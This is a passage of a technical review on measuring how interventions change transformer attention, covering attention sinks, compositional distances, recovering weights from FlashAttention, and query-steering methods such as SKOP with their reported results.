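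Kobayashi and colleagues tested this on BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia. Clark and colleagues had found that many BERT heads attend heavily to [SEP], a special token that separates passages, although changing these weights hardly affected the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that [SEP] contributes little to the output because its vectors $f(x)$ are short where its attention weights are large. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for [SEP] and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. BERT seems to limit the contribution of common words in a similar way, since the length of $f(x)$ rises with a word's rarity (rank correlation 0.75), while the attention weight hardly depends on it (0.06).

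In the example above, suppose $f(x)$ has length 0.05 for the sink and 2 for both A and B. The unmodified contributions are then 0.04 for the sink, 0.30 for A and 0.10 for B, so the sink has 80% of the weight but only 9% of the summed lengths. Change 1 gives 0.04, 0.10 and 0.30, and change 2 gives 0.03, 0.60 and 0.20. The drop of 0.20 in sink mass under change 2 now appears as a doubling of the contributions from A and B.

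Lengths are also an incomplete measure because they ignore direction. If A and B have the same vector, swapping their weights changes the length of each contribution but not the output. Two long vectors can also point in opposite directions and cancel. It is safest to compare the head's output vectors directly as well, which also covers interventions that change the values themselves.

### Attention rows as compositional data

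An attention row is what statisticians call a composition, a list of positive parts of a whole, such as the shares of different minerals in a rock, where only the ratios between parts are informative. The statistician John Aitchison developed methods for such data in the 1980s. *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) applies them to attention heads. It focuses on whether to keep the sink in the row or drop it and rescale the rest, a choice that papers rarely report.

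Papamichalis and Ruane illustrate the problem with three heads. Head $p$ has weights 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 on the sink and two words. Head $q$ has 0.70, 0.24 and 0.06, so it splits its attention between the words in the same 4 to 1 ratio. Head $r$ has 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08, so it has the same sink mass as $p$ but the opposite preference between the words. When the sink is included, $r$ is closer to $p$ by cosine similarity (0.996, against 0.969 for $q$). When the sink is removed, $q$ is identical to $p$, and the similarity of $r$ to $p$ falls to 0.471. Removing the sink also reverses the ranking under JS divergence and Euclidean distance (the straight-line distance between the rows). Papamichalis and Ruane prove that all three measures must reverse in cases built like this one once the shared sink mass of $p$ and $r$ is high enough.

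A strong sink also narrows the range of values these measures can take. If two rows each have at least 0.80 of their attention on the sink, their cosine similarity is above 0.94 even if they share no other tokens, and their JS divergence is below 0.14 nats. A similarity of 0.95 between the rows before and after an intervention is therefore very little evidence about what changed in a head with a strong sink.

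The alternative is the Aitchison distance. It takes the logarithm of each weight, subtracts the row's average logarithm, and computes the Euclidean distance between the results:

$$d_A(p,q) = \sqrt{\sum_j \left( \ln\frac{p_j}{g(p)} - \ln\frac{q_j}{g(q)} \right)^2}$$

where $g$ is the geometric mean of the row. Since softmax weights are exponentials of the attention scores up to a common factor, $\ln (p_j/g(p))$ is just token $j$'s score minus the row's average score. The Aitchison distance is thus an ordinary distance between two rows of scores once the part that softmax ignores has gone. For a vector $r$ added to a head's queries at strength $\lambda$, it has a simple form as long as the keys have not changed:

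$$d_A(p,q) = \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt d}\sqrt{\sum_j \big(r\cdot(k_j-\bar k)\big)^2}$$

with $\bar k$ as the average key. Doubling the strength doubles the distance, whereas total variation levels off as it approaches 1.

The distance splits exactly into a part for the sink and a part for the content:

$$d_A(p,q)^2 = d_A(\pi_p,\pi_q)^2 + \big(b(p)-b(q)\big)^2, \qquad b(p) = \sqrt{\tfrac{n-1}{n}}\;\ln\frac{s}{g_{\text{content}}}$$

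Here $\pi_p$ and $\pi_q$ are the content attention of the two rows, $n$ is the number of tokens and $g_{\text{content}}$ is the geometric mean of the weights on the content tokens. Papamichalis and Ruane call $b$ the sink balance. In the earlier example, change 1 has a distance of 1.55, all from the content part, and change 2 has a distance of 0.80, all from the sink balance. Dropping the sink first doesn't affect the content part, but it can change the full distance because it removes the sink balance.

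The argument for using $d_A$ is based on how it responds to two operations that occur inside attention. Adding the same biases to both rows' scores does not change $d_A$. Multiplying both rows' scores by the same factor, as a change of softmax temperature does, multiplies $d_A$ by that factor and keeps all rankings the same. Papamichalis and Ruane prove that any distance with these two properties must be a multiple of $d_A$ if it also treats all tokens alike and obeys the parallelogram law of ordinary geometry.

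One objection to log-ratios is that the model adds up values in proportion to the weights, not their logarithms. A fall from 0.010 to 0.001 has the same log-ratio as a fall from 0.50 to 0.05, but usually affects the output far less. Papamichalis and Ruane reply that they don't claim models compute with log-ratios. They also found that pairs with a weight below one in a million accounted for at most 4.6% of the squared content distance in GPT-2 and under 0.7% in the other models. However, they measured this on averaged rows cut to 64 tokens, and the share may be larger in single rows over thousands of tokens.

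### How often the verdict reverses

Papamichalis and Ruane examined nine language models and one vision transformer to find out how often the choice matters. They ran the language models on 2,000 passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and kept each row's weights on the first 64 tokens, rescaled to sum to 1. They then took the geometric mean of each head's rows. For 50,000 random sets of three heads, they checked which of two heads was closer to the third, once with the sink and once without. The table shows how often the two answers differed.

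| Model | Average sink mass | Cosine | JS | Euclidean | Entropy and content entropy disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (vision) | 0.04 | 22.4% | 17.3% | 23.2% | 9.1% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.08 | 33.5% | 30.6% | 31.0% | 40.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.28 | 43.2% | 43.9% | 44.3% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.52 | 43.5% | 42.4% | 43.8% | 21.7% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.59 | 41.0% | 40.3% | 41.3% | 33.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.64 | 41.7% | 40.4% | 42.4% | 30.4% |
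| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 36.1% | 35.0% | 38.1% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.68 | 43.9% | 42.5% | 44.3% | 29.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.84 | 46.1% | 44.1% | 47.2% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.86 | 45.0% | 43.7% | 46.7% | 37.0% |

If the two answers were unrelated, they would differ half the time, and the Llama models come close to that. The small Pythia models have high rates partly because the geometric average amplifies a sink that the rows share. In Pythia-70M, the sink mass rises from 0.08 in the rows to 0.43 in the averages. With ordinary averages, the rates across all ten models still range from 18% to 45%. By construction, the content distance never reverses, so the lack of reversals isn't evidence for it.

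These figures come from comparing different heads of one model, whereas checking an intervention means comparing the same head before and after it. The algebra is the same if $p$ is the unmodified row and $q$ and $r$ are the rows after two different interventions. The rates may well differ, though, because a mild intervention leaves the rows much closer together than those of two arbitrary heads.

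The last column concerns entropy, which mixes the sink and the content according to an exact identity:

$$H(p) = H_b(s) + (1-s)\,H(\pi), \qquad H_b(s) = -s\ln s - (1-s)\ln(1-s)$$

In change 2 above, $H(\pi)$ stays at 0.562 nats while $H(p)$ rises from 0.613 to 0.898, only because the sink shrank. Papamichalis and Ruane checked whether average entropy and average content entropy moved in the same direction from each layer to the next. The two moved in opposite directions in 9% to 47% of these steps, depending on the model. These percentages are based on few steps. The lowest is one step in 11, and the highest, for Llama-3.2-1B, is seven in 15.

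They see the same confusion in training. Some researchers watch for falling attention entropy as a warning sign, since very low values accompany unstable training. In Pythia-410M, attention entropy fell from 3.63 to 1.52 nats, while content entropy changed by only about 0.6 nats. Content entropy left 30% of the fall unexplained at 70 million parameters, 53% at 160 million, 70% at 410 million, 95% at 1 billion and 79% at 1.4 billion. These figures came from an exploratory analysis. Their advance prediction, which used a different measure of content spread, failed at the three smallest sizes. The advice to report $s$ and $H(\pi)$ separately instead of $H(p)$ still holds, because it follows from the identity alone.

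Conclusions from such comparisons can also depend on the sink. Clark and colleagues grouped BERT's 144 heads by JS divergence. Papamichalis and Ruane rebuilt this analysis and found that 68 heads give most of their attention to [SEP]. With the special tokens kept, the clustering recovers these 68 heads as a group almost intact (an overlap of 0.87 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect). Without them, the overlap falls to between 0.46 and 0.49, and the clusters agree with those made with the special tokens no better than chance.

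### Does the content distance find the heads that matter?

A measure could be consistent and still not track anything the model depends on, so Papamichalis and Ruane used the distances to prune attention heads. They called a head redundant if it was close to another head, removed the most redundant 20% of heads, and measured perplexity, a score for prediction error in which lower is better.

| Model | Unpruned | JS with sink | JS without sink | Content distance | Two random selections |
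|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.3 | 2,094 | 70.5 | 63.6 | 187, 296 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.1 | 311 | 25.3 | 40.2 | 39, 309 |
| GPT-2 small | 43.5 | 74.5 | 106 | 105 | 314, 171 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 20.4 | 33.4 | 593 | 378 | 54, 47 |

In the Llama models, dropping the sink prevents a severe failure, and the choice between JS and the Aitchison distance matters much less. In GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, keeping the sink works better, and in Pythia-1.4B the content distance does far worse than random selection. Comparing heads only within a layer makes the content distance the best criterion for both Llama models and Qwen2.5, but it raises GPT-2's perplexity to about 449.

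Average sink mass does not predict whether keeping the sink helps a model, since GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 both have 0.68 and behave in opposite ways. Papamichalis and Ruane noticed that sink mass varied more between heads in the models where keeping the sink helped. They set a rule based on this, then tested it on three new models. It was right on one, wrong on another, and gave no prediction for the third. The split therefore shows which part of attention has changed but not which part a given model depends on, so someone checking an intervention has to report the change in both parts.

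### Why fast attention code does not return the weights

All of these measures need the attention weights, which most models in ordinary use never store. The basic method of computing attention produces a full table of weights for every head. With 8,192 tokens, each table has about 67 million entries. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 such tables, which would fill about 137 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. Moving this much data in and out of the graphics chip's main memory is slow.

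FlashAttention, the best-known fast method, computes the same output without building the table. It works through the keys and values in small blocks that fit into the chip's fast memory. For each row it keeps only the largest score so far ($m$), the running sum of $e^{\text{score} - m}$ ($\ell$), and a running weighted sum of the values. When a block contains a larger score, FlashAttention rescales both sums before adding the new terms. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) sets out the algorithm line by line.

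Suppose the scores are 0, 1 and 2, and the first block holds 0 and 1. Then the maximum is $m = 1$ and the sum is $\ell = e^{-1} + 1 = 1.368$. The next block contains the score 2, so $m$ becomes 2, the method rescales the old sum to $1.368 \times e^{-1} = 0.503$, and $\ell$ becomes 1.503. The method now has the total it needs to divide by, but it has already discarded the individual terms of the first block, so it never holds a complete row of final weights.

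It does keep one number per row, the log-sum-exp $L_i = m + \ln \ell$, because training needs it. *DART* (2026), a paper on long inputs, explains how to recover the weights from it by computing the scores again:

$$a_{ij} = e^{\,s_{ij} - L_i}$$

In the example, $L_i$ is 2.408, so the weight for the score 2 is $e^{2 - 2.408} = e^{-0.408} = 0.665$. Someone who wants just the sink mass can therefore compute only one score per row, against the sink's key.

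Most researchers switch to the basic method, called eager attention. *Attention backends*, a page in Hugging Face's documentation for the most widely used model library, describes all the options as the same computation done in different ways. They still round differently, so the unmodified and modified runs should use the same one. Dumas (2025) presents *nnterp*, a tool that gives access to the attention weights in many kinds of models and also requires eager attention. It finds the weights by a variable name in the library's code, so a new release of the library can break it.

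### Testing the recording code

Such breakages often go unnoticed. Dumas describes a library update that changed the format in which Llama and Qwen layers returned their results, causing unnoticed errors in many experiments. His tool therefore runs several tests whenever it loads a model, including checks that attention weights sum to 1 and that interventions affect the output. He calls these sanity checks, not guarantees. The sum check, for example, would not detect a row taken from the wrong head, because that row also sums to 1.

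Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, go further with an encoder model that picks one of several answer options. They replaced the model's attention code with their own so that they could record and block attention. On 48 test items, the model chose the same answers with both versions of the code, and the scores from which it computes its answers differed by at most 0.00006. In every head, each row of attention weights summed to 1. They also patched a layer with its own activations. This should change nothing if the code reads from and writes to the same place, and the difference was exactly 0.0.

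Any test in which nothing should change needs to be paired with a test in which something must change. An intervention that never reaches the model also passes the self-patching test, and it leaves the attention maps unchanged.

### A fair comparison

The two runs must use identical tokens, including the start token, which only some software adds automatically. If the intervention acts while the model writes text, a researcher can let the unmodified model write a continuation and then feed that text to both models. The causal mask gives later tokens a weight of exactly 0, which has no logarithm, but when the tokens are identical, these zeros are in the same positions in both runs and can be left out. Weights that round to 0 need a tiny substitute, and Papamichalis and Ruane use one millionth.

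The next step is to compute each measure row by row, average over the rows of each head, and only then look across heads. Averaging the heads' maps first can hide opposing changes. If one head's sink mass rises from 0.60 to 0.80 while another's falls from 0.80 to 0.60, their average stays at 0.70. The choice of sink should also be stated, because Papamichalis and Ruane found that treating the first four tokens as sinks, instead of only the first, reversed 1% to 18% of verdicts even for the content distance.

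Averaging attention over heads can still be useful. Khan and colleagues compared where their model attends with where blocking attention changes its answer. Attention averaged over the heads of each layer tracked the effect of blocking across layers fairly well (rank correlation 0.73), but there was no relation across individual heads (0.01). A large change in one head is therefore weak evidence that the head matters.

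The size of a change in attention can be judged against the natural variation between inputs. The same model run twice on the same tokens gives the same weights apart from rounding, so almost any difference after an intervention is real, including many that are trivial. *Sparse Attention for Video Generation Acceleration via Growing Sparsity and Reduced Search* (2026) plots attention entropy in video models separately for each of ten prompts, and the spread of such curves shows what is ordinary. If a head's sink mass has a standard deviation of 0.10 across inputs, a fall of 0.20 is unusual, but the same fall is ordinary in a head with a standard deviation of 0.30. For measures that compare attention token by token, one can replace an unimportant word in the prompt with another of the same length in tokens and measure how much the unmodified model's attention rows change. A value within the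 normal range can still be wrong for a particular input, as when a head that normally responds to apostrophes starts to respond without one.

Finally, a random perturbation of the same size shows how much of the change any disturbance would cause. For steering, this is a random vector of the same length added at the same layer and positions, and for pruning, it is the removal of the same number of randomly chosen heads. One or two draws are not enough. The two random selections in Llama-3.2-3B gave perplexities of 39 and 309, so the content distance, at 40.2, looks slightly worse than one and far better than the other. The control must also be as strong as the edit. Khan and colleagues erased a direction that encoded the names of the answer options and saw no effect, but the erasure was weaker than the random edit they compared it with, so the result doesn't rule out that the model uses that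 direction.

Vectors of the same length can also change attention by different amounts when added to the queries. Luo and colleagues found that each head's keys vary mainly along a few directions. A random vector lies mostly outside these directions, so it changes attention less than its length suggests, and an intervention can easily have a larger effect. A random mixture of the head's own key directions, scaled to the same length, would be a stricter control.

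## Steering experiments in which attention moves

Steering usually weakens some of a model's other abilities. For example, a vector that makes the model's answers more truthful often makes it worse at arithmetic. Luo and colleagues argue that when the vector acts on attention queries, a main cause of this loss is attention rerouting, a shift of attention from some tokens to others. They study a method called DISCO-Q. For each head, it takes the average query on examples of a behaviour and subtracts the average query on counterexamples. It then adds a multiple of this difference to the head's queries while the model runs.

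### How a steered query moves attention

Adding $\lambda r$ to a head's queries shifts the score of token $j$ by $\delta_j = \lambda\, r\cdot k_j/\sqrt d$, the only new term in the product $(q_i + \lambda r)\cdot k_j/\sqrt d$. The original query does not appear in this term, so the shift is the same whichever token is reading. In the softmax, the shift multiplies each weight by $e^{\delta_j}$, and dividing by the new total brings the sum back to 1:

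$$\tilde a_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}\, e^{\delta_j}}{\sum_m a_{im}\, e^{\delta_m}}$$

The ratio of the weights on two tokens $j$ and $j'$ therefore changes by a factor of $e^{\delta_j - \delta_{j'}}$, which depends only on the product of $r$ with the difference between their keys.

Suppose one focus token has a score of 3 and ten other tokens have scores of 0. The focus token gets $e^3/(e^3+10) = 0.67$ of the attention. If steering narrows the gap from 3 to 2, its share falls to $e^2/(e^2+10) = 0.42$. The share is the same whether steering lowers the focus token's score by 1 or raises the other ten scores by 1.

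When a row has several focus tokens, the gaps can change by different amounts. Luo and colleagues show that the log-odds of the focus-set mass, $\ln\frac{M}{1-M}$, change with steering strength at a rate equal to a weighted average of $\delta_a - \delta_b$ over all pairs of a focus token $a$ and another token $b$. In the example, every gap falls by 1, so the log-odds also fall by 1, from 0.70 to −0.30.

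The derivation covers one layer at a time. Steering in these experiments acts in every layer, so the keys in later layers change too. Luo and colleagues extend the argument to vectors added just before a head computes its queries and keys. Such a vector also changes the keys in the same layer, but they argue that this adds the same amount to every score in a row. That is true only if every key receives the same addition. The additions differ when steering acts on generated tokens but not on the prompt. They also differ in models with RoPE, such as Llama, because RoPE rotates the added vector by a different angle at each position.

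### Evidence that focus tokens lose attention

In the unsteered model, most heads put 80% of their attention on about 15 tokens or fewer, and this number hardly grows as the context lengthens from about 100 to 360 tokens. Luo and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards power-seeking on prompts unrelated to power. At strength 4, the focus set lost at least 0.10 of the row's attention in 31% of cases (each case is one head at one generation step) and at least 0.25 in 10%. The number and size of the losses increased with steering strength.

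On 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, power-seeking steering at strength 5 lowered accuracy from 75% to 53%. In 11% of the steered responses, the text wrongly stated that the problem left out necessary information. In one problem, a pizza delivery costs $15 and the task is to find the total with a tip, but the response said that the cost of the pizza was missing. Such errors fit the rerouting account, but they can explain at most half of the 22 points lost. They also don't always come from a failure to read the prompt. Another response correctly used a car's speed of 60 miles per hour and then said that the speed was unknown.

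Query steering needs some rerouting of attention, so a useful remedy has to distinguish harmful shifts from helpful ones. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent rerouting by finding the main directions in which each head's keys vary and removing them from the steering vector. Removing every direction in which the keys vary would eliminate the steering effect, because a steered query affects a head's output only through the attention weights. Removing just the directions that account for 20% of the variance eliminated most of the gain on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, though the model's other scores recovered.

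### How SKOP works

The proposed remedy is SKOP (Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections). It tries to remove only the part of the steering vector that moves attention between the focus set and the remaining tokens, which Luo and colleagues call the tail.

1. Run the unsteered model on 4,000 calibration examples, divided equally among arithmetic, instruction following, physical common sense and the reading of long passages. At each step, find every head's focus set and tail.
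2. Pair focus tokens with tail tokens, subtract their keys, and average the products of these differences into a second-moment matrix:

$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[(k_a - k_b)(k_a - k_b)^{\top}\big]$$

3. Find the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ with the largest eigenvalues, taking as many as are needed to account for 90% of the total. With these as the columns of $U$, replace the steering vector by $\tilde r = r - UU^{\top} r$.
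4. Rank the heads by $r^{\top}\Sigma r / \|r\|^2$, the expected squared disturbance of the gap between focus and tail scores per unit of squared vector length (up to a constant factor). Use $\tilde r$ in the top 20% of heads and the original $r$ in all others.

For example, consider a head of width two, without the scaling by $\sqrt d$. The query is (1, 0). Focus tokens A and B have keys (3, 0) and (3, 1), and ten tail tokens each have the key (0, 0.5). The scores are 3 for A and B and 0 for each tail token, so the focus set holds 0.80 of the attention. A steering vector of (−1, 1) changes the query to (0, 1). The scores become 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for each tail token, and the focus set's share of the attention falls to 0.18.

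The key differences are (3, −0.5) and (3, 0.5), so $\Sigma$ is diagonal, with entries 9 and 0.25. The first direction accounts for 97% of the total. SKOP removes it, leaving a steering vector of (0, 1) and a steered query of (1, 1). The scores are now 3, 4 and 0.5, and the focus-set mass is 0.82. Attention still moves from A to B, and the ratio of their weights is the same as under the original vector. Luo and colleagues suspect that SKOP steers mainly through such shifts within the focus set, but they have not tested this separately.

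SKOP only approximates its aim. The change in focus-set mass depends on gaps weighted by attention, but $\Sigma$ weights all sampled pairs equally. Squaring the gaps also discards their sign, so SKOP removes shifts that would increase attention to the focus set as well as those that would reduce it.

### Results on Llama 3.1 8B

Luo and colleagues chose the steering strength that worked best for each of four target behaviours, and averaged the model's scores on unrelated tasks across those four settings. A language model rated power-seeking on a scale from 1 to 4. In the table, CAA adds a vector to the residual stream, Angular Steering rotates activations, and SADI adapts its vector to the input.

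| Method | Power-seeking | TruthfulQA | Instruction following (IFBench) | Science questions (ARC) | Common sense (HellaSwag) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.83 | 46.1 | 26.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
| CAA | 2.49 | 76.8 | 14.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 14.0 |
| Angular Steering | 2.13 | 56.9 | 19.5 | 59.2 | 59.7 | 60.5 |
| SADI | 2.58 | 75.9 | 15.5 | 48.8 | 58.8 | 58.6 |
| DISCO-Q | 2.55 | 66.1 | 11.5 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 22.5 |
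| SKOP | 2.51 | 65.9 | 25.0 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 |

SKOP steers almost as strongly as DISCO-Q and avoids most of the damage. On GSM8K it scores 66.6, against 22.5 for ordinary query steering, which recovers 44 of the 53 points that ordinary query steering loses. The test used only 100 problems, so a score near 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 points. SKOP's lead over Angular Steering could therefore be chance, but its lead over ordinary query steering is too large to be.

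The choice of calibration data affects how well SKOP does, but most of the benefit does not depend on the arithmetic problems from GSM8K in its calibration set. Luo and colleagues repeated the TruthfulQA experiment with calibration sets from a single source. The average over the four unrelated tasks was 42.7 with reading passages alone and 52.4 with instruction-following examples alone, compared with 55.5 for the mixed set and 26.6 for ordinary steering.

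In another experiment, the model had to retrieve a fact hidden in a long text while a steering vector pushed it to put its answer in quotation marks.

| Context length (tokens) | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, unsteered (%) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Retrieval, DISCO-Q (%) | 99.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 | 81.7 | 72.6 |
| Retrieval, SKOP (%) | 99.8 | 99.5 | 95.0 | 92.1 | 88.2 |
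| Quotation marks, DISCO-Q (%) | 88.5 | 82.3 | 65.5 | 53.8 | 36.4 |
| Quotation marks, SKOP (%) | 84.6 | 82.1 | 79.8 | 76.5 | 71.6 |

At 16,000 tokens, SKOP recovers about 60% of the lost retrieval accuracy. Under DISCO-Q, steering also weakens as length increases, so disturbing attention seems to interfere with the target behaviour as well as retrieval. This experiment covers one model and one formatting task.

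### Whether rerouting causes the loss

Any harm from query steering must begin with changed attention, but the harmful change may not be the loss of focus-set attention in particular. Luo and colleagues tested this by splitting each steering vector into the component SKOP retains and the component it removes. They steered only the 20% of heads most at risk, at strength 4. Utility here is the average of HellaSwag and GSM8K scores.

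| Vector used in the risk heads | TruthfulQA | Utility | Cases where the focus set loses at least 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 | – |
| Full vector | 54.5 | 43.8 | 48.2% |
| Retained component | 53.5 | 66.9 | 11.8% |
| Removed component | 47.8 | 54.5 | 33.4% |
| Removed component, lengthened to match the retained one | 52.3 | 28.2 | 56.5% |

The retained component gives 88% of the full vector's steering gain with 21% of its utility loss. Lengthening the removed component makes it steer nearly as well, but utility falls below its level under the full vector. In another control, Luo and colleagues steered every head but shortened the original vectors in the risk heads to their length under SKOP. This gave almost the same TruthfulQA score as SKOP (64.5 against 64.1) but much lower utility (36.4 against 62.6). The vector's direction therefore affects utility, which falls steadily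 as focus-set losses become more common.

These controls match the length of the vectors, though, but not how much attention they move. SKOP removes the directions in which focus and tail keys differ most, which probably overlap with the directions in which keys differ in general. The retained component may therefore disturb attention of every kind less than the removed component does. To rule this out, one would compare utility at strengths where both components produce the same total variation.

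Another result does not easily fit the account. Steering 80% of the heads as usual and leaving the risk heads unsteered gave a utility of 56.6. SKOP steers the same 80% but also adds the retained component to the risk heads, and its utility was 62.6. If the retained component were merely harmless, utility should have stayed at about 56.6. Perhaps the component compensates for damage elsewhere, though sampling error could also explain some of the difference, since the GSM8K sample was small.

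A more direct test would run the steered model and rescale each row of attention weights so that its focus set gets the share it had before steering, while keeping the steered ratios within the focus set and within the tail. If utility recovered, the loss of focus-set mass would be the cause. Luo and colleagues leave this kind of separation to future work. Their results do establish that a removable part of the query vector causes most of the harm, which is enough to make SKOP useful.

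### The start token in the focus set

Luo and colleagues do not exclude any tokens from the focus set, so $\Delta M$ is just the change in sink mass wherever the start token alone holds 80% of the attention. According to Barbero and colleagues, this is typical in nearly half the heads of the Llama 3.1 model of the same size.

A negative $\Delta M$ can then mean the opposite of what the rerouting account suggests. In the example with scores of 3 and 0, suppose the focus token is a sink with a value near zero. When its share of attention falls from 0.67 to 0.42, the head loses almost no information from that token. The other tokens' share rises from 0.33 to 0.58, so the head writes about 1.7 times as much to the residual stream as before. Any damage comes from a nearly idle head becoming active. A loss of sink mass is not always harmful, though. *BOS Summary* reports an intervention that moves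 attention from the start token to the prompt and improves performance.

$\Delta M$ can also miss a drop in attention to a relevant word. Suppose a head puts 0.60 of its attention on the sink, 0.20 on a number in the prompt and 0.20 on everything else, and the focus set consists of the sink and the number. If steering changes these weights to 0.75, 0.05 and 0.20, attention to the number falls by three quarters, but $\Delta M$ is zero.

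The sink could also influence SKOP. When the focus set contains only the start token, every key difference includes that token's key, so the differences tend to point the same way. Luo and colleagues chose the second moment over the covariance because the average key difference is large and the covariance would discard it. They also found that a few directions account for most of $\Sigma$. In Gemma-9B, removing two directions per head raised average utility from 12.6 to 43.6, compared with 57.0 without steering. The power-seeking score fell only from 2.61 to 2.49, but their main comparison lists ordinary query steering of Gemma at 1.93, so it is unclear how much the removal weakens steering.

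One would expect a few dominant directions if one unusual key recurred in most pairs, but ordinary words could produce them too. Rebuilding SKOP with the start token left out of every focus set would help distinguish these explanations. If utility still recovered, that would be much stronger evidence that steering draws attention away from relevant words. The failures in long-context retrieval already suggest this, since the model has to find one particular passage, but extra output from normally idle heads could also interfere with retrieval.

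### Steering an audio model towards a sound

Some steering experiments are meant to move attention. Lin and Lee (2026), in *Steering Where to Listen*, worked with models that take both audio and text. They gave a model the same recording with two instructions, one to focus on the meaningful part and one to focus on all of it, and used the difference between the resulting activations as a steering vector. In Qwen2-Audio, adding this vector to the residual stream increased the share of attention on audio tokens, especially in later layers. The share hardly changed when they wrote the instruction into the prompt or used a vector built from the contrast between audio and silence.

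A residual-stream vector can act through values and MLPs without changing attention. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) finds that steering a model's refusals works mainly through these routes. The increase in audio attention is therefore a finding about this vector rather than a consequence of the method.

Lin and Lee then tested whether attention moved to the right place. They made 500 recordings, each with three clips of about five seconds, such as a dog, a rooster and someone speaking French, separated by a second of noise. For each clip, they built a vector by contrasting a question about where that sound occurs with an instruction to analyse everything. They compared attention from text to audio with and without steering in the later half of the layers, and chose the window where it had grown most proportionally. The table gives the percentage of the true interval that this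 window covered.

| | First clip | Middle clip | Last clip | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random window | 20.81 | 41.61 | 20.81 | 27.74 |
| Qwen2-Audio, asked for the start time | 36.86 | 53.04 | 5.61 | 31.84 |
| Qwen2-Audio, change in attention | 36.90 | 73.39 | 72.32 | 60.87 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, asked for the start time | 98.91 | 33.46 | 7.87 | 46.75 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, change in attention | 73.98 | 48.31 | 83.87 | 68.72 |

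The design has a built-in control, since three vectors applied to the same recording should move attention to three different places. On average over 48 recordings, they did. The measure also divides by the total attention on audio tokens, so a change in sink mass alone cannot affect it. Accuracy varies by position. On the middle clip, Audio Flamingo 3 does only slightly better than a random window, which covers that clip more often than the others. Each window also had the correct length from the start.

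The experiment shows that the models represent where a sound occurs even when they cannot report it. Lin and Lee did not test whether steering improves the models' answers to questions about the recordings.

### Restoring attention to an interrupting speaker

A shift in attention can also be part of how steering fixes a fault in a model. Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, studied models that listen and speak at the same time. The intermediate layers of such a model tend to predict the user's next sounds while it listens and its own output while it speaks. When a user interrupts, the PersonaPlex model takes about 0.6 seconds to switch, and it often misses the first word.

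Chang and colleagues subtracted the average activation during speaking from the average during listening. They added the resulting vector to the residual stream at the start of an interruption, over three time steps with decreasing strength. They tested this on 100 interruptions that begin with the essential word, such as "Banana is a red fruit, right?" They measured how often the reply was correct and how often it named the first word.

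| Model | Measure | No interruption | Interruption | Interruption with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | Correct reply | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| | First word named | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Moshi | Correct reply | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| | First word named | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Raon-SpeechChat | Correct reply | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| | First word named | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

The first-word measure is more convincing than the correctness of replies, because no model replies correctly more than half the time, even without an interruption. Half of the statements are true, so a model that always agreed with the user would do at least as well. In PersonaPlex and Moshi, steering recovers over 90% of the loss in first-word recognition. The smaller gain in Raon-SpeechChat is within sampling error.

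Chang and colleagues measured how much weight later time steps gave to each moment of the interruption, averaged over the heads of one layer. The opening moments received less attention when the model was interrupted than when it had been silent, and steering restored that attention to nearly the normal level. They present these results only as heatmaps. They did not freeze or swap the attention patterns, so the restored attention may be a result of better listening rather than its cause.

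The experiment also shows why the choice of reference matters. Comparing the steered and unsteered runs on the same interruption would show a large change in attention, which a researcher might count as damage. The better reference is the run without an interruption, in which the model processes the question properly.

### Steered states that stay in the cache

When a language model generates text, it stores each token's keys and values in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for later tokens. If steering adds a vector to the residual stream at one layer, all later layers compute that token's keys and values from the steered state and cache them. Later tokens can still attend to these cached values after the steering stops. The model does not cache queries, but steering them also has lasting effects because it changes what heads write to the residual stream, and therefore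 the keys and values in later layers.

*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) compares steering with prompting. A prompt adds a token that other tokens can attend to, while steering changes the key and value of an existing token. For a given query token at one layer, the paper constructs a change to one existing token that has exactly the same effect on the attention output as an extra prompt token. It then examines how well the same change works for other query tokens.

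The effect on attention can build up over a conversation. Suppose a query gives equal scores to 100 prompt tokens and 200 generated tokens, so the prompt gets a third of the attention. If steering has changed the generated tokens' keys so that their scores rise by 1, the prompt's share falls to 0.16. The model then attends more to its own steered text and less to what the user wrote.

Experiments over many turns show a decline that is consistent with this. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts in 20-turn conversations, with the cache kept throughout and the settings chosen on the first turn. With CAA, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the intended concept fell from 36% to 10% because the model began repeating itself. With the paper's own method, the share fell from 93% to 80%. *Activation Steering for Aligned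 Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar problem in Llama-3.3-70B. With a method that kept the activations far from their usual range, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% by turn 9 in a test with dismissive behaviour, but stayed below 5% in a test with dishonest behaviour.

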